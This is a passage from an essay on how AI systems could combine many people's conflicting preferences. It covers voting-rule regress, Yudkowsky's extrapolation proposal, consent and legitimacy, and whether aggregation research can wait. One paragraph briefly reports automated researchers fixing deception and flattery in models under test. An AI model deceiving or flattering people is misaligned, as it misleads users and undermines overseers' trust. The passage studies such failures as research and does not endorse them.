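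The experiment covered only pairs of people with numerical ratings, and it did not ask the models to predict which rule those people would consider fair. A model might predict this well even if its own choices varied. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a model's default judgment is stable. Models were more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others when they discussed moral dilemmas in groups than when they answered alone.

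### A vote on voting rules

Suppose an AI accurately predicts which aggregation rules each person thinks are fair, and people disagree. Their views about rules then form another preference profile, which also needs an aggregation rule. If people disagree about that rule too, the same problem arises again.

The earlier 100-person example shows why a vote may not help. Plurality selects a full answer to the risky request, the Borda count selects a partial answer, and instant runoff selects a refusal. If people care only about the response, they rank the three rules by the response each would select:

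| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Plurality | Borda count | Instant runoff |
| 35 | Instant runoff | Borda count | Plurality |
| 20 | Borda count | Instant runoff | Plurality |

Plurality wins this vote if the ballots are counted by plurality, with 45 first places. Instant runoff wins if they are counted by instant runoff, because the Borda count is eliminated and its 20 supporters' votes move to instant runoff, which then beats plurality 55 to 45. The Borda count wins if they are counted by the Borda count, with 120 points to 90 for each of the others. Each rule wins under its own count, and the same would happen in a second vote on how to count the first. Asking people to rank the rules by fairness would not help if they disagreed about fairness in the same pattern, because the winner would still depend on the counting rule.

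Broad agreement can stop the regress. If more than two thirds of people rank one of three rules first, that rule wins under plurality, instant runoff, pairwise majority and the Borda count. The developer then needs to choose between counting methods only if an unusual one is still under consideration, such as one that gives every person a veto. In the compromise experiment, support for the product was just above two thirds with charts and well below it without them. Those participants were choosing between health policies, not voting on rules, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that agreement could be close enough to the threshold for a question's wording or presentation to matter.

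There may be wider agreement on more basic principles. Google DeepMind (2020) points to human rights, which have significant international support and which people can justify from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. An AI that modeled people well could probably identify these shared principles and rule out procedures that violate them. But many voting rules, including all three in the table, respect human rights.

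Another way to stop would be to find a rule that always selects itself. If only plurality and the Borda count are on the ballot, a plurality vote elects the Borda count, because 55 of the 100 people prefer its response. In Maskin's earlier example, the Borda count loses to pairwise majority in the same way. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) summarizes a result about this property that the economist Semih Koray proved in 2000. Suppose a rule treats all options alike, respects unanimity, and selects itself whatever people's rankings are and whichever rival rules are on the ballot. It must then satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, Arrow's theorem implies that the only such rule is a dictatorship. A dictator can always vote to remain dictator, so a rule's selecting itself is no evidence that it is fair.

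A rule can also fail when the group using it votes repeatedly on whether to keep it. Suppose five people decide yes-or-no questions by majority, and each is equally likely to be on either side of any future question. Each person can expect to be on the winning side 69 percent of the time. Three of them could raise their own chance to 75 percent by voting to count only their votes from then on, and they have enough votes to pass the change. Gafni proves that under similar assumptions, only a dictatorship is sure to survive every proposal to replace it. His basic model assumes that voters look only one step ahead. People who foresaw that they might be excluded next could decide to keep the rule.

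Results are less bleak for rules that must treat everyone equally. Gafni reports a theorem by Barberà and Jackson that simple majority is the only stable rule of this kind when a group uses the same rule to decide ordinary questions and to change the rule itself. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), describing the same paper, says there may be no stable rule in general. Either way, someone has to require equal treatment before the voting starts.

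### Three decisions before the first answer

Yudkowsky could reply that his system does not have to settle every disagreement. If volitions do not cohere, it may conclude that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense, and it should then fail safely instead of forcing an answer. Failing safely ends the regress, but inaction is also an outcome. A system that waits for agreement on the risky request gives no answer, which is close to the first choice of the 35 people who want a refusal and the last choice of the 45 who want a full answer.

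Baum's paper *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* challenges approaches like Yudkowsky's from the other end, because designers must make its three decisions before the system can begin. The 2004 proposal contains a provisional answer to each:

| Decision | Yudkowsky's starting point | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (whose views count) | Everyone alive now | Also represent animals or future generations |
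| Measurement (how to identify them) | What people would want with more knowledge and reflection | What they want now |
| Aggregation (how to combine them) | Strength and clarity of agreement, with extra weight for objections | One vote per person |

Each answer leaves hard cases. Infants are alive now, but extrapolating from an infant's mind might not lead to anything like a human adult. For measurement, designers must decide how far to extrapolate, because distant versions of ourselves might want things we cannot understand. Yudkowsky discusses both problems. He would leave some questions, such as whether to include chimpanzees, to later rounds of the process.

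Later rounds may confirm the starting point instead of correcting it. Suppose a company asks whose views should determine how its chatbot handles risky requests. The chatbot has 60 users, and 50 other people could be harmed by what those users do with its answers. 35 users think only users' views should count, while the other 25 users and all 50 outsiders think everyone's should.

| Who votes | Count only users | Count everyone | Result |
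|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 35 | 25 | Only users count |
| Everyone | 35 | 75 | Everyone counts |

Each electorate endorses itself, so even a perfect prediction of all 110 opinions would not show which should vote first. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different stable results. In his words, "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would tolerate several endpoints if each were a good world to live in, but somebody must apply that standard.

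Yudkowsky's best argument for starting with collective decisions is that people can later correct a mistake. They can still choose to give each person control over their own affairs, whereas a process that starts by giving everyone permanent individual control has no way to reverse this collectively. When designers are unsure, they should prefer the starting point that people can still change. This is a good reason, and nobody has to derive it from a preference profile. But a rule that is easy to change is also easy to abuse, as in the five-person group. Yudkowsky admits that 80 percent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He still declines to write a bill of rights into the system, since he thinks this would impose the programmers' morality on everyone. He would allow a final human check with the power to switch the system off.

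### Is there a correct rule to discover?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, there may be a correct way to weigh conflicting interests, and a capable AI might discover it as it might discover a theorem. The regress would then be harmless, because the correct rule would not depend on combining people's views about fairness.

This answer replaces the original objection, which relied on modeling what people think. If most people are wrong about fairness, a perfect model of their opinions will reproduce the error. The AI would need to reason directly about morality, using people's judgments as evidence, as a scientist uses measurements that may be faulty. Extrapolation could help to the extent that knowledge and reflection make people's judgments more accurate.

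Yudkowsky allows that if some moral argument would convince every open-minded human who heard it, extrapolating people's views should reveal it. But he thinks it unlikely that everyone will turn out to share one theory. Asked about rights that hold whatever the majority thinks, he replies that the AI can learn of them only from people who believe in them, because they are recorded nowhere else. A moral realist can answer that facts about prime numbers are not recorded in human minds, and that mathematicians discover them by reasoning.

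It is hard to know when the reasoning has succeeded. Mathematicians can check a proof about prime numbers step by step, and they agree on what counts as a valid step. Moore and colleagues point out that philosophers often test rules for combining interests against their own intuitions about particular cases, and reach opposing conclusions. If very capable systems with different training and starting assumptions independently converged on one rule, and could explain why the alternatives fail, that would be some evidence for realism and for the rule. But they might also converge because they had learned from the same books. If they did not converge, a realist could still say that one of them was right, but that claim would not help a developer choose a rule.

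### Predicting consent and having authority

A proceduralist thinks that even a correct rule binds people only if they had a part in adopting it. In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, Weidinger and Gabriel write that everyone AI will affect should have a say in the principles that govern it. They add that developers would need to ask people repeatedly, since their views are likely to change.

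On this view, better prediction cannot replace participation. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) makes a similar point with the secret ballot. People defend it over open voting because it prevents anyone from checking how an individual voted, which they consider more important than measuring preferences accurately. Participation may likewise matter more than accuracy when people adopt an aggregation rule. A referendum gives opponents a chance to change people's minds and produces a decision that voters can later repeal, while even a perfectly accurate forecast does neither.

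Everyday agreements work the same way. Suppose a painter correctly predicts that you would accept an offer to paint your house for $3,000, then paints it while you are away and sends a bill. Most people would say you owe nothing, because you never agreed. Similarly, if people would choose a principle behind the veil of ignorance, that is a reason to think the principle fair, but it does not mean they have accepted it. Weidinger and colleagues say their evidence can inform the choice of principles but cannot conclusively settle it, because the debate is normative.

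Predicted consent does carry weight when nobody can ask the people affected. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably want them to. Yudkowsky describes his proposal partly in these terms, as emergency first aid for humanity until people can vote for themselves. He also says the system's conclusions would have "no moral authority" and that people need not change their opinions to match them, so his proposal is less an attempt to replace consent with prediction than it first appears. But a developer choosing a rule for a chatbot's present users can ask them.

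The proceduralist also faces a regress, because someone must first decide who takes part in adopting a rule, how they vote and what happens to those who lose. Children and future generations can't vote on a rule that may govern them for decades. As with judging manipulation, existing institutions such as legislatures partly solve this. But people who use the same chatbot in different countries share no such institution, so somebody has to start without full authorization. Consulting widely and making the rule easy to change would make this more acceptable, though not as good as prior consent.

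In small groups, it is easy for a model to leave the decision to the people concerned. When Du's prompts did not mention who should choose the method, the models recommended one option in 93 to 98 percent of the conflicts without first asking how to combine the ratings. When the user told the model not to choose the method, GPT recommended an option in one of 1,200 cases, and Claude and Qwen never did. Instead, the models almost always explained which option each method would select and asked which method to use. When both people had the same favorite, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude 98.5 percent of the time and Qwen 82.8 percent.

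But the prompt gave that authority to the user, and the other person had no part in the conversation. If the two disagreed about the method, the model would need some basis for choosing whose answer to follow.

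## Is research on aggregation needed now, or can it be left to later systems?

Even if people must choose the aggregation rule themselves, researchers may not need to study rules today. Later AI systems may do the same research faster and better, and AI safety has other urgent problems. Waiting makes sense if the work will get done anyway and nothing important depends on it before then.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

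One direct comparison comes from Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored ten areas of AI research by how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. Four of the areas were:

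| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

*Preference learning* means learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI system, as reward models do. *Computational social choice* means designing algorithms that turn information about individuals into group decisions. Critch calls his scores entirely subjective and says he hardly deferred to other researchers, so his reasons matter more than the scores.

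Preference learning gets a low score mainly because businesses will pay for it anyway. Companies want to model consumers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements they will click on. In a Future of Life Institute interview from the same year, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch added that most of the world economy sells to individual customers and companies, so anyone who can make AI do what a customer wants will make money. He expects the neglected problems to be those that are both hard and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems that serve different people or countries to cooperate. He also thinks progress in preference learning could do harm, because companies would deploy powerful systems sooner and governments would have less time to agree on treaties.

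Critch expects demand for social choice to come from social and political pressure on companies, for example to make AI fair. He calls this pressure *governance demand*. A company can resist it by claiming that nobody knows how to do what the public asks. This claim is easier to maintain if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away than if they already exist. Researchers should therefore anticipate future demands and publish methods that would meet them, without exaggerating how complete those methods are. For instance, a regulator might one day want developers to check whether training reverses preferences that all raters share. Nasipuri and colleagues have counted such reversals, which shows that the check is possible, at least for a simple reward model.

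Critch considers it "a terrible idea" to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. For example, the Borda count is the only rule that meets one list of reasonable-looking conditions, and Split Cycle is the only rule that meets another. An AI system could recommend the Borda count and correctly prove that no other rule meets the first list. Someone who didn't know the second list might think the proof settled the matter, while someone who knew the field would ask why the first list was better. But checking such a recommendation takes only a few people who know the field, and they already exist. The argument supports maintaining their expertise more clearly than it supports a large program of new research.

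Critch is also more concerned with survival than fairness. In the interview, he says people can work on preventing extinction without first settling whose values AI should follow, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive. His scores therefore don't measure how much research on aggregation would help a minority get fair treatment from a chatbot.

### Do social choice methods need preference learning?

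Several people who replied to Critch's post doubted that the two kinds of research are as separate as his scores suggest. The commenter William_S pointed out that methods for fairness and social choice need preference learning, since a simple formula is unlikely to capture what people consider fair. In the earlier formula from Conitzer and colleagues, the rule W combines the ratings that the function r predicts. If r predicts that someone would rate a response 6 when they would actually rate it 3, a rule meant to protect the least satisfied person may protect somebody else.

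This dependence does not show that preference learning needs more researchers. William_S also found it plausible that commercial incentives would produce the necessary progress. If so, people who care about aggregation can build on preference models that companies pay for.

Another commenter, Nisan, gave a more demanding example, in which an AI system helps two people draft a contract that benefits both, within a policy written by a third. The system would have to be quite reliable at doing what each of them wants, and Nisan doubted that careless alignment would be good enough. Market pressure might therefore produce preference models that satisfy customers but are too unreliable for this use.

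Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that work close to preference learning would help meet governance demands. These demands are usually stated in vague words such as "fair". To meet a demand for fairness, a developer has to work out which behavior counts as fair and then turn this into a training signal, using demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Shah was also more optimistic than Critch that existing ways of governing technology would cope with AI.

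### Making AI do what one person intends

One argument for postponing aggregation starts from a narrow definition of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if it believed the operator liked apples. Christiano treats getting an AI to try to do the right thing as a different problem from figuring out which thing is right. He thinks broader definitions of alignment include many subproblems that are much less urgent and probably need completely different techniques.

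Intent alignment, defined as a system trying to do what its one operator wants, does not cover combining many people's preferences. There is a good reason to solve it first, since a system that is not trying to do what anyone wants will not reliably follow an aggregation rule either. But if aggregation needs different techniques, solving one will not solve the other. Aggregation probably needs different experts too, and a voting theorist who put off working on it might have little to contribute to intent alignment in the meantime.

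How long aggregation can wait also depends on how widely people share control of powerful AI. In a reply to Critch, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered three possibilities:

- One system becomes far more powerful than all others. It must then be democratic by design, or people need a very secure way to control who uses it.
- A limited number of powerful systems belong to companies and governments. Kosoy expects existing inequalities to grow unless regulation gives everyone access.
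- Personal AI systems together have as much power as those of companies and governments. Society could then manage without systems that serve many users at once, provided that the personal systems cooperate well.

The first possibility leaves the least time, because the rule would have to be ready when the system is. Kosoy adds that powerful optimization could amplify any flaw in the rule.

One could still plan to build such a system, align it with its creator, and then ask it how to organize society. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch calls this approach mathematically valid but expects it to fail politically, because powerful institutions would race to be the creator. An agreement on how to settle conflicts might make losing that race less frightening, but only if it was in place before the race began and the rivals trusted one another to keep it.

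### Leaving conflicts to markets, law and elections

In his reply to Critch, Christiano proposed an alternative to new aggregation methods. He argued that if AI systems reliably do what their operators want, firms and governments can use them as they use human staff. Systems that represent individuals can also take part in markets and democracies. People could improve the results by reforming institutions directly or by making AI better at tasks that help guide society, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either. In a later comment, he said that an aggregation procedure inside an AI was unlikely to replace the state, and that it would probably be undesirable if it did.

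Existing institutions have a large advantage, because people know how they work and how to challenge them. If a city has to decide on car-free streets, its council can vote, no matter which AI the councilors use to prepare. Most people would trust that vote more than a calculation by a company's model.

But markets also aggregate preferences, and they give people influence according to what they pay. In the earlier 100-person example, 45 people want a chatbot to answer a risky request in full, 35 want it to decline and 20 want a partial answer. Suppose the 20 are business accounts that pay $200 a month and everyone else pays $20. If customers leave unless they get their first choice, the company keeps $900 a month by answering in full, $700 by declining and $4,000 by answering in part. If the 35 are the business accounts instead, declining brings in the most, at $7,000. Competing companies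 could help by offering each group its own chatbot, but that would not protect outsiders whom a full answer might harm.

Critch replied that making AI serve each user better does not automatically make society healthier. He wants developers to build systems that are transparent and visibly fair from the start. Otherwise, he thinks, people will fight over what the systems are doing and whether it is fair.

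Regulation can protect outsiders, and some of it needs no new research. Koen Holtman, another commenter, once worked for a company that made medical equipment. Regulators require such companies to document every step of development and quality control. They also audit the records and can keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same procedures to powerful AI immediately. Governments could also require developers to publish their aggregation rule, as Mishra suggests, and to keep each rater's answers. Neither requirement depends on a new theorem, which weakens Critch's argument that research must come first.

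A deeper objection is that the choice of aggregation rule is a matter of political legitimacy, which technical work cannot settle. Weidinger and Gabriel's view that everyone AI affects should have a say lends some support to this objection. The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised a related problem in his reply to Critch. He thought Critch treated demands for regulation as good by default, although established companies can capture a regulator and use its rules against new competitors. Voters may also support bad regulations because they have little reason to study the subject. Filan wanted researchers to help meet only legitimate demands, but computer scientists have no special authority to decide which demands are legitimate.

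This objection is right about who should decide, but the people with authority still need to know their options. Suppose a parliament requires chatbots to give minorities influence in proportion to their numbers. Under the proportional veto core, a chatbot serving the 100 people would always give the partial answer. If it drew one person at random and followed that person's first choice, it would answer in full 45 percent of the time, decline 35 percent and give the partial answer 20 percent. Either behavior could count as proportional influence. Researchers can explain the difference before the parliament votes and warn it if the law's requirements contradict each other, as Sen found for individual liberty and unanimity.

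### What AI already contributes to research

The case for waiting has grown stronger since 2020, because AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help with the problem of overseeing AI systems that are smarter than people. In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found fixes for all ten alignment failures in a test, including deception and flattery, without making the models it worked on less capable. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Anthropic had withheld and on models more than four times larger.

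Anthropic makes Claude, so independent replication would be valuable. Even if the results hold up, they come from problems on which Anthropic could define perfect performance in advance, so the automated researchers could try a method, measure its score and try another. In research on aggregation, people often disagree about which score to use. An automated researcher told to minimize worst-case distortion across a whole population would choose Nash learning over the Borda count. It would reject Nash learning if told to help the worst-off group in the earlier coffee data, because Nash learning did worse for that group than a random choice.

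AI systems can now write mathematical proofs, some in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This would suit social choice theory, much of which involves proving which rules meet a given list of conditions. Such checking would probably have caught the incorrect parameter value that Nasipuri and colleagues found in a published proof about reward models.

AI already contributes to research on aggregation. Halpern and Micha acknowledge that AI models helped with their 2026 survey of social choice and alignment, including its conceptual development and writing. They do not specify how much the models contributed, but they say they exercised judgment throughout and fully endorse the result.

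The earlier problem of near-duplicate responses shows which parts of this research AI could take over. The work includes noticing that adding a slightly reworded answer can change the winner, proposing as a condition that it should not, designing a training loss that meets the condition, and proving that it does. A capable system could help with all of these steps. But people would still have to choose the measure of similarity that the method needs, although AI can show them what follows from each measure. They would also need a reason to want the condition, which a proof that a loss meets it does not provide.

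Theorems that no present decision depends on are the safest to leave to later systems. If a proof would take a person a year now and an AI system a week in 2028, and no developer needs it before then, the person could spend the year on something else. Waiting does more harm when systems already in use depend on the answer. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback are already applying the Borda count or something close to it, whether or not anyone studies the alternatives. Waiting can also lose information permanently. If a developer stores only majority labels, no later system can work out from them which raters disagreed.

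Waiting also gives up the safeguard of committing to a rule before anyone can predict whom it will favor.

### What capability and commercial incentives would supply

Disagreement modeling, social-choice aggregation and pluralistic alignment would benefit to different degrees from progress that nobody aimed at them. The entries in this table are judgments, and the middle column relies partly on Critch's argument about incentives:

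| Research | What general capability supplies | What product incentives supply | What neither reliably supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement modeling | Better predictions, especially of groups | Data on what customers like | Data on other people, and a record of each rater's answers |
| Social-choice aggregation | Proofs, algorithms and forecasts of each rule's results | Defaults that keep paying customers | Weight for people who pay little or nothing, and a commitment to one rule |
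| Pluralistic alignment | Responses that explain several views or adopt a requested one | Personalization | Limits on personalization, and a standard for which views to include |

#### Disagreement modeling

Greater capability helps most with modeling disagreement, especially with predicting how groups divide. But developers still have to train systems to do this, as the earlier tests of reward models showed.

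Companies have good reasons to model some disagreements. A chatbot that adjusts the length of its answers to each customer will please both those who like short answers and those who like long ones, and it can request clarification when a request is ambiguous. A company gains much less from learning what people want if they will never be its customers. It may not pay for better data from places such as Myanmar and Pakistan, where general ability helped predictions least, if it expects few sales there. Keeping each rater's answers is cheap by comparison, but it brings no immediate profit to a developer who needs only one label per item.

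#### Social-choice aggregation

Companies fund some research on aggregation. Halpern, who coauthored with Micha, works at Google Research. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and OpenAI published the CoVal data. This is consistent with Critch's forecast that the area would become slightly less neglected by 2030. It also shows that a company may support such work before any law requires it, perhaps to protect its reputation or prepare for regulation.

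Paying for research is easier than adopting a rule that costs money. Incentives can still favor a better rule, because cancellations can reveal strong preferences that comparisons miss. In the earlier Pell Grant example, 80 students slightly preferred to leave the information out and 20 strongly wanted it, so ordinary training left it out. A company that tracked cancellations might notice that leaving it out drove away many of the 20, while including it drove away hardly any of the 80. But the students who need the grant have low incomes, and a company that earns little from them may not mind losing them.

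More capable systems would make it easier to find a rule that protects these students and to prove what that rule guarantees. They would be just as helpful to a company looking for a rule that favors its best customers. Neither greater capability nor profit gives the company a reason to commit to one rule in advance.

#### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the most mixed case. Capable models can already explain several positions or write from a requested perspective. Language models without a built-in veto rule also often wrote statements that few groups could block. Companies will probably pay for personalization because users like it.

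Companies have less reason to limit personalization. Halpern and Micha warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they report that some researchers want limits on it. A user who enjoys agreement may never ask for such a limit, and may prefer a competitor without one. A company could still offer balanced overviews to customers who want them, but it would have to decide which views to include.

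Commercial demand may also support some variety in responses. Halpern and Micha suggest that drawing on several reward models would stop a chatbot from repeating the same few high-scoring answers, which would be especially useful for creative work. A novelist who wants ten different plots will pay for that variety. But the variety doesn't have to reflect how common different views are in any population, so a product that satisfies the novelist could still represent the public badly.

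Suppliers have the least incentive to work on aggregation when the buyer and the people affected are different. A hospital buys the software that schedules its operating rooms, so the supplier has a strong reason to learn what the managers want. The patients are not its customers, so unless the hospital or a regulator insists, the supplier does not have to ask them how the software should weigh one patient's pain against another's longer wait.
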